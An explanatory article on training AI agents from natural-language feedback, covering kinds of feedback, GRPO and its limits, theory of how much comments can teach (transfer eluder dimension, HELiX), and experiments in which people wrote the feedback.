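# Learning agent behaviour from natural-language human feedback

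## Kinds of feedback an agent can learn from

Learning from natural-language feedback means improving an AI agent by telling it in ordinary words what it did well or badly, and often at which point. It is part of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries a task, receives some measure of how it did, and adjusts. For most of the field's history that measure was a number. Language models can read, so people can now give them comments instead, and researchers have tried many ways of using these comments to improve behaviour. In much of this research a second language model writes the comments in place of a person, and those results may not carry over to human teachers.

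An agent here is a system that pursues a task through a series of actions. Most current agents run on a language model. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 1,302 attempts by web agents with expert reviews, represents a trajectory as a sequence of what the agent observes on the page, its reasoning, its action, the next observation, and so on until the last page. The observation can be a screenshot or an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the buttons, fields and links on the page.

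The agent chooses each action using its policy, which *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines as a function that maps everything that has happened so far to a probability for each possible next action. For a language-model agent, the policy depends on the model's weights (the billions of numbers learned in training) and its prompt (the text it reads before it acts). Changing the agent's behaviour therefore requires changing the weights or the prompt.

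Suppose an office worker asks a web agent to order a laptop through the company's service portal. The agent opens the order form, picks the model and types in the address, but it leaves the delivery date empty, so the Submit button stays disabled. The agent clicks the button anyway, 12 times in a row, until it reaches its limit of 15 actions. Lù and colleagues give this familiar fault, repeated clicks on a disabled button, as an example of an agent stuck in a cycle.

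### Learning from scores

Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial. The agent attempts the same task several times, with some randomness in its choices. A program, a person or a model scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actions in the better attempts more likely. Each score must be compared with some standard, because the agent learns nothing from succeeding at a task it always solves. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an established method, trains a second model to predict how well the agent will do and compares each attempt with that prediction. The second model is typically about as large as the agent's own and takes up a lot of memory. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which uses less memory because it compares each attempt with the other attempts at the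 same task instead.

For every attempt GRPO computes an advantage:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's reward, m is the average reward in the group, and s is the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. If two of eight attempts at the laptop order succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the agent's choices in the two successes more likely and its choices in the six failures less likely. GRPO limits how much a single update can gain from changing any one choice, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as rapidly becoming the standard for training agents, so it is the natural baseline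 for methods that use richer feedback.

An agent trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that, with rewards of 1 and 0, the update for one task points from the failures towards the successes and scales exactly with s = √(k(G − k)) / G, where k is the number of successes in a group of G attempts. In a group of eight, s is 0.5 for four successes, 0.33 for one and 0 for none. If the agent clicks the dead button in all eight attempts, those attempts don't change its behaviour.

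*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes a simple fix, giving each success +1 and each failure −1 regardless of the other results in the group. Eight failures then push the agent away from what it tried, but they give no hint about the empty date field, which the agent still has to find by luck.

When researchers apply GRPO to agents, it also gives every action the score for the whole attempt, as *StraTA* (2026) explains. In a failed order, picking the right laptop gets the same −0.58 as the ninth click on Submit. If the agent clicked the dead button twice in a successful attempt before noticing the missing date, those two clicks get +1.73. Such errors tend to average out over enough attempts, because useful actions occur more often in successes than in failures, but this can take many attempts when each one is long and success is rare.

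### One failed order, six kinds of feedback

An outcome reward is a number that scores the final result, here 0. A program often supplies it by checking the final state of the website against rules written for the task. But in *AgentRewardBench*, the official rules of the underlying benchmarks counted as successes only 55.9% of the attempts that expert reviewers judged successful.

Experts can also create a designed metric by defining in advance which behaviour to look for. The reviewers who worked with Lù and colleagues answered whether each attempt achieved the goal, whether the agent took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it looped through actions without making progress. The laptop order gets a "yes" for looping. This is more useful than the bare 0 because it identifies the type of fault, but it doesn't show where in the attempt the loop occurred. A person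 or model also has to apply the metric. When Lù and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, it detected between 17% and 59% of the loops that the experts had marked. Oddly, it detected the most when it was given neither the screenshot nor the text outline of the page.

Step labels grade single actions. For *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set built from the work of agents that operate desktop software, people marked an action as correct if it raised the chance of eventual success and as incorrect if it lowered that chance. Opening the order form is correct. The dead click is awkward, because it leaves the form exactly as it was. It counts as redundant, and the annotators mostly left redundant actions out: they do less harm than wrong ones and are much harder to identify reliably. (With a limit of 15 actions, every wasted click does lower the chance of success a little.)

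A trainer who has step scores can use them in GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version that credits each step with the sum of the normalised scores from that step onwards. Under that rule, low scores for the twelve clicks that followed the choice of laptop also reduce the credit for that choice.

A preference is a choice between two attempts. A person who compares the failed order with an attempt in which the agent found the empty field and finished the job will prefer the second. People can also rank two failures. They might favour an agent that stopped after three clicks and reported the problem, so a preference can be informative even when every outcome reward is 0. A preference still carries very little information. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts an outcome reward or a preference label as a single bit per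 attempt.

Song and colleagues put demonstrations at the other extreme. A person does the task while the agent's developers record it. For example, the person opens the form, fills in every field including the date, and clicks Submit once. The record contains a complete solution, but it takes a lot of work to make and is hard to collect in quantity. The agent also has to work out which one of the many differences from its own attempt mattered.

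A critique is a comment in ordinary language on what the agent did, why it was good or bad, or what to do instead. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that fits the laptop order: "If you find that the button is disabled, don't click it again." Song and colleagues place text feedback between the one-bit reward and the demonstration. A critic can locate an error, name the constraint that the agent violated or suggest a fix, with less effort than doing the whole task.

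Critiques vary greatly in how much useful information they give the agent. "You did badly" adds nothing to a score of 0. The comment about the button identifies the bad action but leaves the agent to discover the empty date field. "Submit is grey because you left the delivery date empty" would probably have let the agent complete the order at once.

### Three distinctions

Feedback can be a score or a comment, it can judge results or steps, and it can grade or advise. These are separate distinctions, though people often conflate the first with the other two.

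| Feedback | Form | Subject | Evaluative or directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | number | final result | evaluative |
| Designed metric | usually a number or a yes/no | whatever its designers chose | evaluative |
| Step label | number | one action | evaluative |
| Preference | choice between two | usually whole attempts | evaluative |
| Demonstration | recorded actions | every step | directive |
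| Critique | words | result, steps or both | either or both |

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and distinguishes nine dimensions of feedback. These include the person's intent, how much behaviour the feedback covers (a single state, a segment, an episode or the agent's behaviour in general) and whether the person judges one thing or compares several.

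Verbal feedback can be converted into numbers. Metz and colleagues mention the simplest converter, a sentiment classifier that maps a remark to −1, 0 or +1. It would presumably turn the button comment into −1, which doesn't record that the comment was about a button. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) objects that such conversions discard most of the information and can be arbitrary. For example, no single number correctly represents both the praise and the blame in "you filled in the form well, but stop clicking Submit".

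Process-level feedback evaluates particular steps, in numbers or in words. A step label can be a single digit, and a written critique can address only the outcome. For example, an agent learns nothing from "You never ordered the laptop" that a score of 0 did not already convey. The outcome of an attempt also does not determine the quality of its steps. *CUARewardBench* labels bad actions inside successful attempts and good actions inside failed ones, and describes judgements of outcomes and steps as orthogonal. Feedback on steps can also arrive after the attempt is over. The annotators for *AutoLibra* commented only after seeing a complete attempt, but a remark about a disabled button still concerns particular clicks.

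Evaluative feedback rates an action, and directive feedback indicates how to change it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, give two examples of user replies. "Thanks, looks good" is purely evaluative, while "You should have checked the file first" is directive and also implies that the agent did something wrong. Feedback can also come from software. A passing test is evaluative, and an error message that points to a specific line of code is directive. Wang and colleagues argue that the two kinds complement each other. Directive feedback is richer, but many replies contain none, whereas almost any reaction, even a user asking the same question again, allows some estimate of whether the last action was good. Standard reinforcement learning from scores can use only the evaluative part.

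Directive feedback can be wordless, as in a demonstration, but words make it more general. Besides evaluating and instructing, Metz and colleagues list the intent of describing, which means stating a rule or constraint, such as that a certain type of wooden surface always needs a special cleaner. The button comment also states a rule. It begins with "if", so it applies to forms that neither the critic nor the agent has seen yet.

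### Where a critique takes effect

The same comment can also take effect at different stages. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by when language affects the agent. Language as a "grounding signal" acts when people define the task, including its goal and rewards. "Deliberative feedback" acts while the agent is working and doesn't change its weights. A "learning signal" acts during training and does change them. Tayal and colleagues present these categories as a way to organise the field rather than as strict divisions, since many methods fit more than one. For example, a coding agent may take its goal from a written bug report, revise its code after reading error messages, and later be trained on the record of its own successes and failures.

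During the current attempt, the critique is extra text for the agent to read. The worker types the button comment after the third click, the agent looks for another way forward, and the order goes through, but the agent retains nothing from the comment afterwards. Song and colleagues found that training does not automatically fix this. When they used ordinary reinforcement learning to reward a model over two tries, with a critique from an automated judge in between, the second try improved and the first hardly did. The model had learned to use criticism when it received some, but users mostly want a good answer before they have criticised anything.

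A developer can instead store the comment in the agent's prompt or in a memory that the agent consults at the start of each task. Tayal and colleagues treat memory as an extension of deliberative feedback, because the lesson remains available after the attempt without any change to the weights. The lesson lasts as long as the note is kept, provided that the agent retrieves it at the right moment. People can read, correct or delete the note, and may well need to, because a bad or outdated note carries its mistake into every later task. For example, if a portal's Submit button is inactive only for the few seconds that a page takes to load, "don't click it again" is poor advice.

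The comment can also change the reward. A programmer, or a language model that writes code, adds a rule that subtracts points whenever the agent clicks an inactive element. Tayal and colleagues classify this as grounding because it alters what counts as success, though they acknowledge the overlap with training. The rule affects the agent only after someone trains it with the new reward. Developers can also use the rule to train later models, even if they replace the one that prompted the comment. The result depends on how well the rule translates the comment. If the penalty is too harsh, for example, an agent might learn to avoid Submit buttons altogether.

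Changes to the weights affect every later interaction, without the agent having to look up a note. Tayal and colleagues arrange the methods that make such changes by how much of the feedback's language they keep. At one end, the model trains on the original task, the full critique and the corrected attempt together. Other methods use the critique only to decide which attempts are good enough to train on, or reduce it to a score for each step. At the other end, the model learns only which of two attempts somebody preferred. Self-distillation trains a model to produce without a hint what it produces with one, and aims to keep the benefit of the hint after it is removed. Mistaken lessons also persist in the weights, and a developer cannot delete them as easily as a line from a prompt.

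## Theory: what a comment can teach that a score cannot

A bit is the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss. A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit, and usually less. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the result of an attempt carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, use this formula to argue that pass/fail rewards are most informative when the agent succeeds half the time, where H is exactly 1. At a success rate of one in eight, H is 0.54, and at 5% it is about 0.29. Failure is then so likely in advance that hearing about it changes little. The paper also gives the chance that a group of N attempts contains both a success and a failure, 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ. At a 5% success rate, about 66% of groups of eight contain only failures, and GRPO learns nothing from them.

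A critique contains many more bits than a score, in the sense that its exact wording is harder to guess, but most of those bits are useless to the agent. A comment is useful to the extent that it narrows down the better actions. Suppose that one of 16 fields is blocking the laptop order and each is equally likely. "The delivery date is missing" identifies the field, which supplies log₂ 16 = 4 bits about what to do next. Three paragraphs about being careful with online forms supply none. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) expresses the same idea as mutual information, the number of bits by which the agent's knowledge reduces its uncertainty about the best action. The paper posits, but doesn't prove, that critiques greatly increase this number.

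A written comment can carry less information than a score. *DIANOIA* (2026), a paper on systems of several cooperating models, gives the example of a coding task with a 40% success rate. A reliable pass/fail test supplies all 0.971 bits of information about whether the code is correct. A language model's written review of its own work, assumed to reject 15% of correct programs and accept 10% of wrong ones, supplies only 0.446 bits. The reviewer is wrong only 12% of the time, but more than half of the information is lost. The calculation covers only the review's verdict, so a review that also located the bug could still be more informative than the test.

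### From scores to comments

*LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023) named the problem "Learning from Language Feedback" and introduced eight sets of tasks for studying it, from writing poems to parking a simulated car. The agent reads an instruction, acts and reads comments. The benchmark computes a score only to measure progress and never shows it to the agent. During the tasks, a program writes the comments by filling in templates, without using people or language models.

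The benchmark offers five types of feedback, which Cheng and colleagues took from research on education. For the laptop order they might look like this:

| Type of feedback | Example |
|---|---|
| Current performance | "The order has not gone through." |
| Why a past action was good | "Opening the order form was right, because all orders start there." |
| Why a past action was bad | "Clicking Submit did nothing, because the button was disabled." |
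| An action to try | "Fill in the delivery date." |
| An action to avoid | "Don't click Submit again yet." |

A reward can express only the top row. Cheng and colleagues point out that it also arrives only after the agent has acted, so the agent must work out what the task is while learning how to do it. They concede that if the instruction is clear enough for the agent to recognise success by itself, it can always do without comments by trying things until one works. In such cases, language can only make learning faster.

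In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) modelled the set-up mathematically to find out how much faster an agent can learn from comments than from scores. In each round the agent chooses one action, which can be a whole attempt such as a complete solution to a maths problem, and reads one comment. Each action has a reward between 0 and 1 that the agent never sees. The agent's regret is the gap between the best possible reward and the expected reward of its chosen action, summed over all rounds. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

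The agent cannot observe the reward it is trying to maximise, so it reasons about hypotheses. A hypothesis is a text that describes the problem fully enough to determine both the rewards and the comments. In film recommendation, for example, a hypothesis could describe the user's tastes. Xu and colleagues assume that one of the available hypotheses is true, and that the agent can tell how good each action would be under any given hypothesis. They don't assume that the agent can predict what a critic would write.

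The agent also has a hypothesis verifier, which takes an action, a comment and a hypothesis and returns a loss between 0 and 1. The loss is 0 if the hypothesis is consistent with the comment. The verifier can rule out wrong hypotheses, but a hypothesis that passes may still be wrong. Xu and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the agent bets on heads and the comment is "match", the verifier rejects 0, because a match would have been impossible, and keeps the other two. A comment that the coin seems to favour tails would also count against 0.5.

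Finally, the feedback must be unbiased, meaning that no false hypothesis has a lower average loss than the true one over the comments an action might attract. Individual comments can be wrong, as long as they don't consistently support a particular false hypothesis.

### Transfer eluder dimension

The difficulty of a problem now depends on how long the agent can remain uncertain about rewards. The transfer eluder dimension measures this. It is the length of the longest series of attempts in which, before each attempt, two hypotheses could both fit all the comments so far and still imply different rewards for that attempt. When the dimension is small, a few comments settle every question about rewards.

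Formally, let ℓ(a, o, h) be the verifier's loss for action a, comment o and hypothesis h, and let r(a, h) be the reward of a if h is true. An action a is ε-transfer dependent on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if, for every pair of hypotheses h and h′,

Σᵢ ( E[ℓ(aᵢ, o, h)] − ℓmin(aᵢ) ) ≤ ε²  implies  |r(a, h) − r(a, h′)| ≤ ε

Here E is the average over the comments the agent would read if h′ were true, and ℓmin is the lowest average loss that any hypothesis achieves on those comments. The left side measures how badly h fits a world where h′ is true. If the implication fails for some pair, a is ε-transfer independent of the earlier actions. The ε-transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, each action is ε′-transfer independent of those before it.

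The ordinary eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013, uses differences in reward on both sides. Xu and colleagues replaced the left side with evidence from comments. Their version is called "transfer" because the agent uses comments to draw conclusions about rewards.

### One hidden solution, four kinds of feedback

The paper's main example is a problem whose solution has L steps, each with S possibilities. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues derive the order of the transfer eluder dimension for four kinds of feedback. The last two columns of the table give numerical examples.

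| Feedback | Order | S = 10, L = 5 | S = 100, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| Position of the first wrong step | S × L | 50 | 500 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | constant | constant |

These are orders of growth, so they leave out constant factors. A bare "wrong" eliminates one combination out of 100,000. If the agent knows where its first error is, it can keep everything before that point and try the ten options for one step at a time. With a correction, it doesn't need to search, and each comment settles at least one more step. A full solution gives the agent every step after one attempt.

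The correction is the only partial help in the table that doesn't become less useful as the number of options grows. This matters for language-model agents because they can write almost anything at each step. Knowing that step three is wrong helps much less when there are a million alternatives to it.

But the huge drop between the top two rows doesn't require language, because a number or a row of step labels would show the position of an error just as well. The same is true of another example in the paper, in which the agent has to guess a string of L zeros and ones. Marking each digit right or wrong reduces the dimension from 2^L to 1, because a wrong 0 must be a 1. For 20 digits, ticks and crosses are enough to reduce it from about a million to 1. So the argument for process-level feedback in general is stronger here than the argument for words. Words are useful in the third row, where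 the feedback has to include what to do instead.

### HELiX

Xu and colleagues also built an algorithm, HELiX, that uses comments to eliminate hypotheses. In each round it does the following:

1. It keeps the hypotheses whose average loss on all comments so far is close to the lowest, and drops the rest for good.
2. It checks whether a single action is best under every remaining hypothesis. If so, it takes that action.
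3. Otherwise it finds the hypothesis that promises the highest reward, and takes the action that would earn it.

Suppose the laptop order is stuck and three explanations remain: the date is missing, the address is invalid, or the page is still loading. No action is best under all three, so the agent acts on the most promising one and fills in the date. Either the order goes through or the next comment counts against that explanation. This follows a standard reinforcement learning principle called optimism under uncertainty. The check in step 2 stops the agent from exploring once the same action is best under every remaining explanation.

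Over T rounds, the regret of HELiX is at most of order

T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. The average regret per round therefore falls like T^(−1/4), which is slow: to halve it, the agent needs 16 times as many rounds. Standard methods that see the reward need only four times as many. HELiX matches them if the verifier's loss has a suitable form, such as a squared error. The dimension appears under a square root, so if everything else is equal, going from 100,000 to 5 shrinks the bound by a factor of about 140.

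In the practical version, a language model proposes three hypotheses and an action for each, then scores every action under every hypothesis. If one action scores highest under all three hypotheses, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent takes the action with the highest single score under any hypothesis.

Xu and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, on two games. In Battleship, the agent had 20 shots to sink three hidden ships. After each shot, it read whether it had hit a ship, the type of any ship it hit, and a map of its shots so far. In Minesweeper, it had 20 turns to uncover the safe squares of a grid, guided by the numbers on the squares already open. The game software produced all the feedback. HELiX collected more of the hidden reward than the same model prompted to think of one hypothesis and act on it, and the margin was large in Minesweeper. It also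 did better than a version without step 2.

These tests compare two ways of using the same feedback, and no agent learned from scores alone. The tests therefore support the algorithm more than the claim that comments beat rewards. HELiX also used about four times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) as the simpler agent in both games, so some of its lead may come from the extra computation.

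### When comments are at least as good as rewards

Is it ever better to have the number? Not if the feedback is what Xu and colleagues call discriminative. This means that whenever two hypotheses disagree about the reward of an action, the comments on that action allow the verifier to tell them apart. More precisely, there must be a constant C such that, for all hypotheses h and h′ and every action a,

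|r(a, h) − r(a, h′)|² ≤ C × E[ℓ(a, o, h′) − ℓmin(a)]

where the average is over comments written when h is true. The transfer eluder dimension, with the loss multiplied by C, is then no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension for learning from rewards. The proof is short. If two hypotheses fit the comments on past attempts almost equally well, they must predict similar rewards for those attempts. Any series of attempts that could keep surprising a reader of comments could therefore also surprise a learner who saw the rewards.

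In practice, the condition requires the comment to contain the score in some form that the agent can extract. "Seven out of ten, because the date is missing" qualifies, but "You chose the right laptop" does not, because it can be true whether the order succeeded or failed. Xu and colleagues also class preferences and demonstrations as generally not discriminative, because they don't reveal how much reward an action earned. Such feedback may still be very useful, but this result doesn't cover it. A cautious developer could meet the condition by collecting a score with every comment.

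The result also compares only the dimensions. If the loss is only known to be bounded, HELiX still has the slower T^(3/4) guarantee, so a learner with a slightly smaller dimension could have a weaker guarantee than one that uses only the score.

### Biased, vague and misread comments

The most demanding assumption is probably that feedback is unbiased. Consistent mistakes, unlike random ones, don't cancel out over many comments. If a reviewer always blames slow pages for failures that empty fields cause, HELiX may drop the true hypothesis early, and it has no step to restore it.

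Xu and colleagues calculate how small errors affect the regret bound. If the verifier's average loss for the true hypothesis can exceed the minimum by Δ, the bound grows by an extra amount of order √Δ every round. An error of 0.01 can thus add something like 0.1 per round to the bound, however long the agent learns. The calculation is the same whether the critic wrote something misleading or the agent misread a good comment. If the agent instead misjudges by up to δ how good actions would be under a hypothesis, the bound gains a term proportional to δ every round.

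Xu and colleagues checked ten Battleship games by hand and found that the hypotheses a real model was considering included the true one at about 96% of steps. That is encouraging, but a person reviewing an agent's work might give misleading feedback, which Battleship software never does.

*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which describes a system for matching users with language models, has a more reassuring result for an algorithm that learns from other evidence and uses the user's words as an adjustment. Each unit of informative language lowers the bound on regret by one unit, and each unit of misleading language raises it by at most one. Bad advice does limited damage because the algorithm never relies on it alone, though the damage adds up if the advice is bad in every round.

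A vague comment such as "Be more careful" is consistent with every hypothesis, so the verifier eliminates none of them and the agent learns nothing, however many such comments it receives. The transfer eluder dimension is infinite for completely uninformative feedback, such as random text.

However, a problem with infinite dimension can still be easy to learn. Suppose every comment names the best action, and the rewards of all other actions could be anything. The dimension is unbounded because the agent never finds out what those other actions are worth, but it doesn't need to know, and HELiX solves the problem in one step. The dimension therefore gives an upper limit on difficulty but no lower limit. Xu and colleagues leave finding a proper lower bound as an open problem, and note that nobody can estimate the dimension directly when the learner is a language model. The theory can explain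 why some comments help more than others, but it can't predict how many comments a given agent will need.

*RetroAgent* (2026) extends the framework to agents that write lessons for themselves and look them up later. Its version of the dimension counts how many policies the agent must evaluate before the lessons in its memory resolve the relevant uncertainty. This works only if the lessons reflect what earns reward. Because the agent critiques itself, a misunderstanding can affect both its actions and the lessons it writes about them.

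### Training on rare successes

HELiX learns by reading, without changing the model's weights. Song and colleagues analyse training that does change them. Such training relies on a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight. In the simplest method, each attempt adds to the gradient its reward multiplied by the direction that would make the attempt more likely. Failures have a reward of 0, so they add nothing.

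Song and colleagues prove that if an agent succeeds with probability p, the signal-to-noise ratio of a single attempt is at most √p in any direction. The number of attempts needed grows with the inverse square of that ratio, so finding even the sign of one component of the gradient takes on the order of 1/p attempts. That means about 20 attempts at a 5% success rate and 1,000 at 0.1%, multiplied by a factor that depends on the desired confidence.

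Even if more attempts produce successes, those successes may push the weights in only a few directions, for example because they all resemble one another. Song and colleagues show that reward-only training can then make almost no progress in the remaining directions for many updates, even with the exact gradient. If the agent can't improve without moving in those directions, its performance plateaus.

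Critiques offer a way round this, because a failed attempt gets one too. One of the two methods that Song and colleagues propose trains the agent to predict the critique of its own attempt, in addition to earning reward. They prove that this moves the model's internal representation in the directions that rewards neglect, if the critiques vary enough along those directions and the agent's predictions differ systematically from what the critic writes. The proof applies only to a simplified model early in training, while the attempts still come from the starting policy. It also doesn't show that rewards go up, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. An agent could in principle become good at predicting criticism without acting on it. (In their experiments, with a larger model as the critic, scores did rise.)

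Their other method is self-distillation with the critique as the hint, in which the agent trains on answers it revised after reading a critique. Very good critiques can be a problem if training compares the revised answers with one another, as GRPO would, because the agent learns nothing when all of them succeed. With groups of eight and a 95% success rate after the critique, that happens about 66% of the time. The agent learns nothing equally often when 95% of attempts fail, because then all eight usually fail.

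Song and colleagues therefore compare each revised answer with the average score of the first attempts. If 5% of first attempts succeed and all the revised answers do, every revised answer gets an advantage of +0.95, which shrinks to zero only when the agent no longer needs the critique. They prove that this comparison adds no bias if training also reweights each revised answer by how likely the agent was to give it unprompted. In practice, they leave out the reweighting and accept some bias, because the weights vary so much for long answers that training becomes unstable.

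## Experiments in which people wrote or spoke the feedback

The theory assumes that people's comments are right on average and that the agent can interpret them. Only experiments with people can test whether they give such comments. Few researchers have run such experiments, because people are slower and more expensive than a language model. People also wrote the comments used in *AutoLibra* and in some reward models trained on critiques, but those projects used the comments to measure behaviour. The experiments that used people's comments to change behaviour involved games, short programs, summaries and robots.

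### Rewards from chat messages

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, studied how people teach when nobody tells them what form their feedback should take. They recruited 208 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paired them as teacher and learner in a computer game. The learner steered a robot around a screen with 20 coloured shapes, five in each corner. Each round lasted eight seconds, which was only long enough to visit one corner. Each shape was worth between −10 and 10 points, and only the teacher could see the values. After each round, the teacher typed whatever they liked into a chat box.

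The 104 pairs played ten rounds each, producing 1,040 messages. About 63% contained evaluative feedback, such as "Keep it up excellent". About 34% described what was valuable, as in "The light-blue squares are high valued", and only 6% named something the learner should have done, as in "Top left would have been better". Teachers mostly began with descriptions and switched to praise as the learner improved.

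To a program that only detects sentiment, all three of these examples are simply positive. Sumers and colleagues therefore extracted two things from each message: its sentiment, and the features of the game that it was about. They then assumed that

sentiment ≈ f · w

where f lists the features that the message refers to and w is the value of each feature to the teacher. "Keep it up" refers to whatever the learner has just collected, "top left" to the objects in that corner, and "light-blue squares" to blue squares wherever they are. After each message, the program updates its estimate of w to fit the sentiment.

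Another 148 people then each taught one of three artificial learners. A "literal" learner that applied the method as described earned 34.7% of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds. A "pragmatic" learner earned 42.8%. It also assumed that naming a feature without an opinion is praise ("pink circles" means that pink circles are good) and that features the teacher never mentions matter less. A small neural network trained on the earlier games earned 35.0%. Human learners had earned 44.3%, but unlike the programs, they saw their score after every round.

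Two simple assumptions about how people talk added eight points, with the same kind of teacher and the same freedom to write anything. The learners also improved faster with a live teacher than with replayed messages written for a different learner, presumably because a live teacher responds to the latest mistake. The experiment shows that people's unprompted remarks contain enough information to learn from, but it doesn't show that they are better than other feedback, because no learner received only scores or preferences.

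The method relied on hand-written lists of words for each colour, shape and corner, which would be impractical for most real tasks. Later researchers used language models to interpret the comments instead.

### Training on corrected work

A comment can also help to produce a better answer, which then becomes training data. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, called their version of this Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF). For programming, it works as follows:

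1. The model attempts a task, and the researchers keep a program that fails its tests.
2. A person writes a critique that explains what is wrong and how to fix it.
3. A second model, the refiner, reads the task, the program and the critique, and writes several corrected versions.
4. The researchers run the tests again and discard every version that still fails.
5. They train the original model to produce a corrected program from the task description alone.

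Because the last step leaves out the critique, this is close to self-distillation, except that a separate model makes the corrections.

Chen and colleagues tried ILF on CodeGen-Mono, a small open model, with 974 Python tasks for beginners. They hired annotators to critique and correct programs for tasks that the model had failed in all 30 attempts. The annotators took an average of 27 minutes to do both. The refiner learned from 44 of these examples. It then received critiques for 128 other tasks and produced a working program for 78 of them.

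The table shows how often the model's first answer was correct on 100 other tasks.

| Training data | Correct at first attempt |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 26% |
| The benchmark's own solutions | 22% |
| Programs corrected by the annotators | 33% |
| Programs corrected by the refiner, using human critiques | 36% |
| Programs corrected by InstructGPT, using its own critiques | 19% or 25%, depending on the prompt |

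Chen and colleagues say that ILF used only 122 critiques, but that count excludes the 50 that didn't lead to a working program. ILF's lead over the annotators' own corrections is also only three points on 100 tasks. The benchmark's solutions did surprisingly badly as training data, perhaps because some were written in a style unfamiliar to the model. The refiner's programs were closer to what the model would have written anyway, so some of the gain may come from training data that was easier to learn from, regardless of what the critiques said.

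Another test is better evidence that the content of the critiques mattered. Before any training, Chen and colleagues gave the model either the critique of its own program or the critique of a different one. The chance that at least one of ten programs was correct was 13.8% with the right critique and 4.0% with the wrong one.

The last row of the table is an early comparison of human and model-written critiques. InstructGPT's critiques were more often wrong or irrelevant, and they covered fewer bugs. Collecting its critiques for up to 200 tasks didn't close the gap. However, InstructGPT also wrote the corrections, so both the critic and the refiner changed, and the experiment can't show how much of the gap was due to the critiques. InstructGPT is also very old now, and Chen and colleagues expected the gap to narrow as models improved.

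They also applied ILF to summaries of Reddit posts, using 5,000 critiques that each addressed a summary's most important fault. Summaries can't be checked with tests, so a language model chose among five revisions. People preferred its choice to a random revision only 56% of the time, compared with 65% for the longest revision.

Human judges then compared the ILF model's summaries of 698 new posts with human-written ones. The ILF model's summaries won 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model trained on the annotators' own summaries and 27.3% for one trained on the unrevised first drafts. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so ILF's lead over training on human summaries could easily be due to chance.

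In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model on the annotators' choices between pairs of summaries and used it to pick the best of 64 drafts. The chosen summaries beat those from all the models that had only had extra training, including the ILF model, though this method takes far more computation per summary. Using the same reward model to choose among 64 summaries from the ILF model raised the win rate to 50.8%, about level with the human writers, so the critiques and the preferences apparently provided different information.

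The summarization results also depended on who wrote the critiques. In an earlier version of the study, from 2022, the researchers wrote the feedback themselves, and 100 critiques were enough to beat the model that had written the first drafts, but 100 from hired annotators were not. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because their own comments often spelled out what the new summary should include, while the annotators' comments were more varied.

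Later work kept the idea of training on revised answers but mostly replaced the annotators with language models, as Song and colleagues did.

### Comments in place of preferences

*From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) compared comments directly with preferences, using human feedback for both. The agent crosses a grid of 50 squares in ten steps, each up or to the right. It is supposed to follow a path that the human teacher can see but the agent can't. Pictures of household objects, such as a clock or a sofa, serve as landmarks.

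After each attempt, the teacher types a comment. GPT-4o receives the comment, the squares that the agent visited and the positions of the landmarks. It classifies the comment as either a judgement of what the agent did or a suggestion to do something else, then lists the squares the comment refers to and labels each one 1 (on the path) or 0 (off it). For example, "Go above the clock" becomes a 1 for the square above the clock, even if the agent has never visited it. The agent uses the labels to update its estimate of how likely each square is to be on the path, then takes the route whose squares have the highest total estimate.

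The researchers recruited 26 people, mostly students, who gave 772 pieces of feedback, four per run. About half (384) were free comments. The rest were choices between two routes or brief verdicts such as "amazing", which the agent converted into a single sentiment score for the whole route.

The comments did not help much at first. One participant wrote "follow the gray path until you reach the star", but the language model had no information about the path or the star. Four such comments worked about as well as four preferences (p = 0.55), and no run produced exactly the right path.

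Other participants received short instructions to judge each route on its own and to identify squares by step number or nearby furniture. Their comments were no longer than before, at about 17 words, but four comments cut the agent's error to about a third of its original level. The agent found the exact path in 25.5% of runs, compared with none when it learned from preferences.

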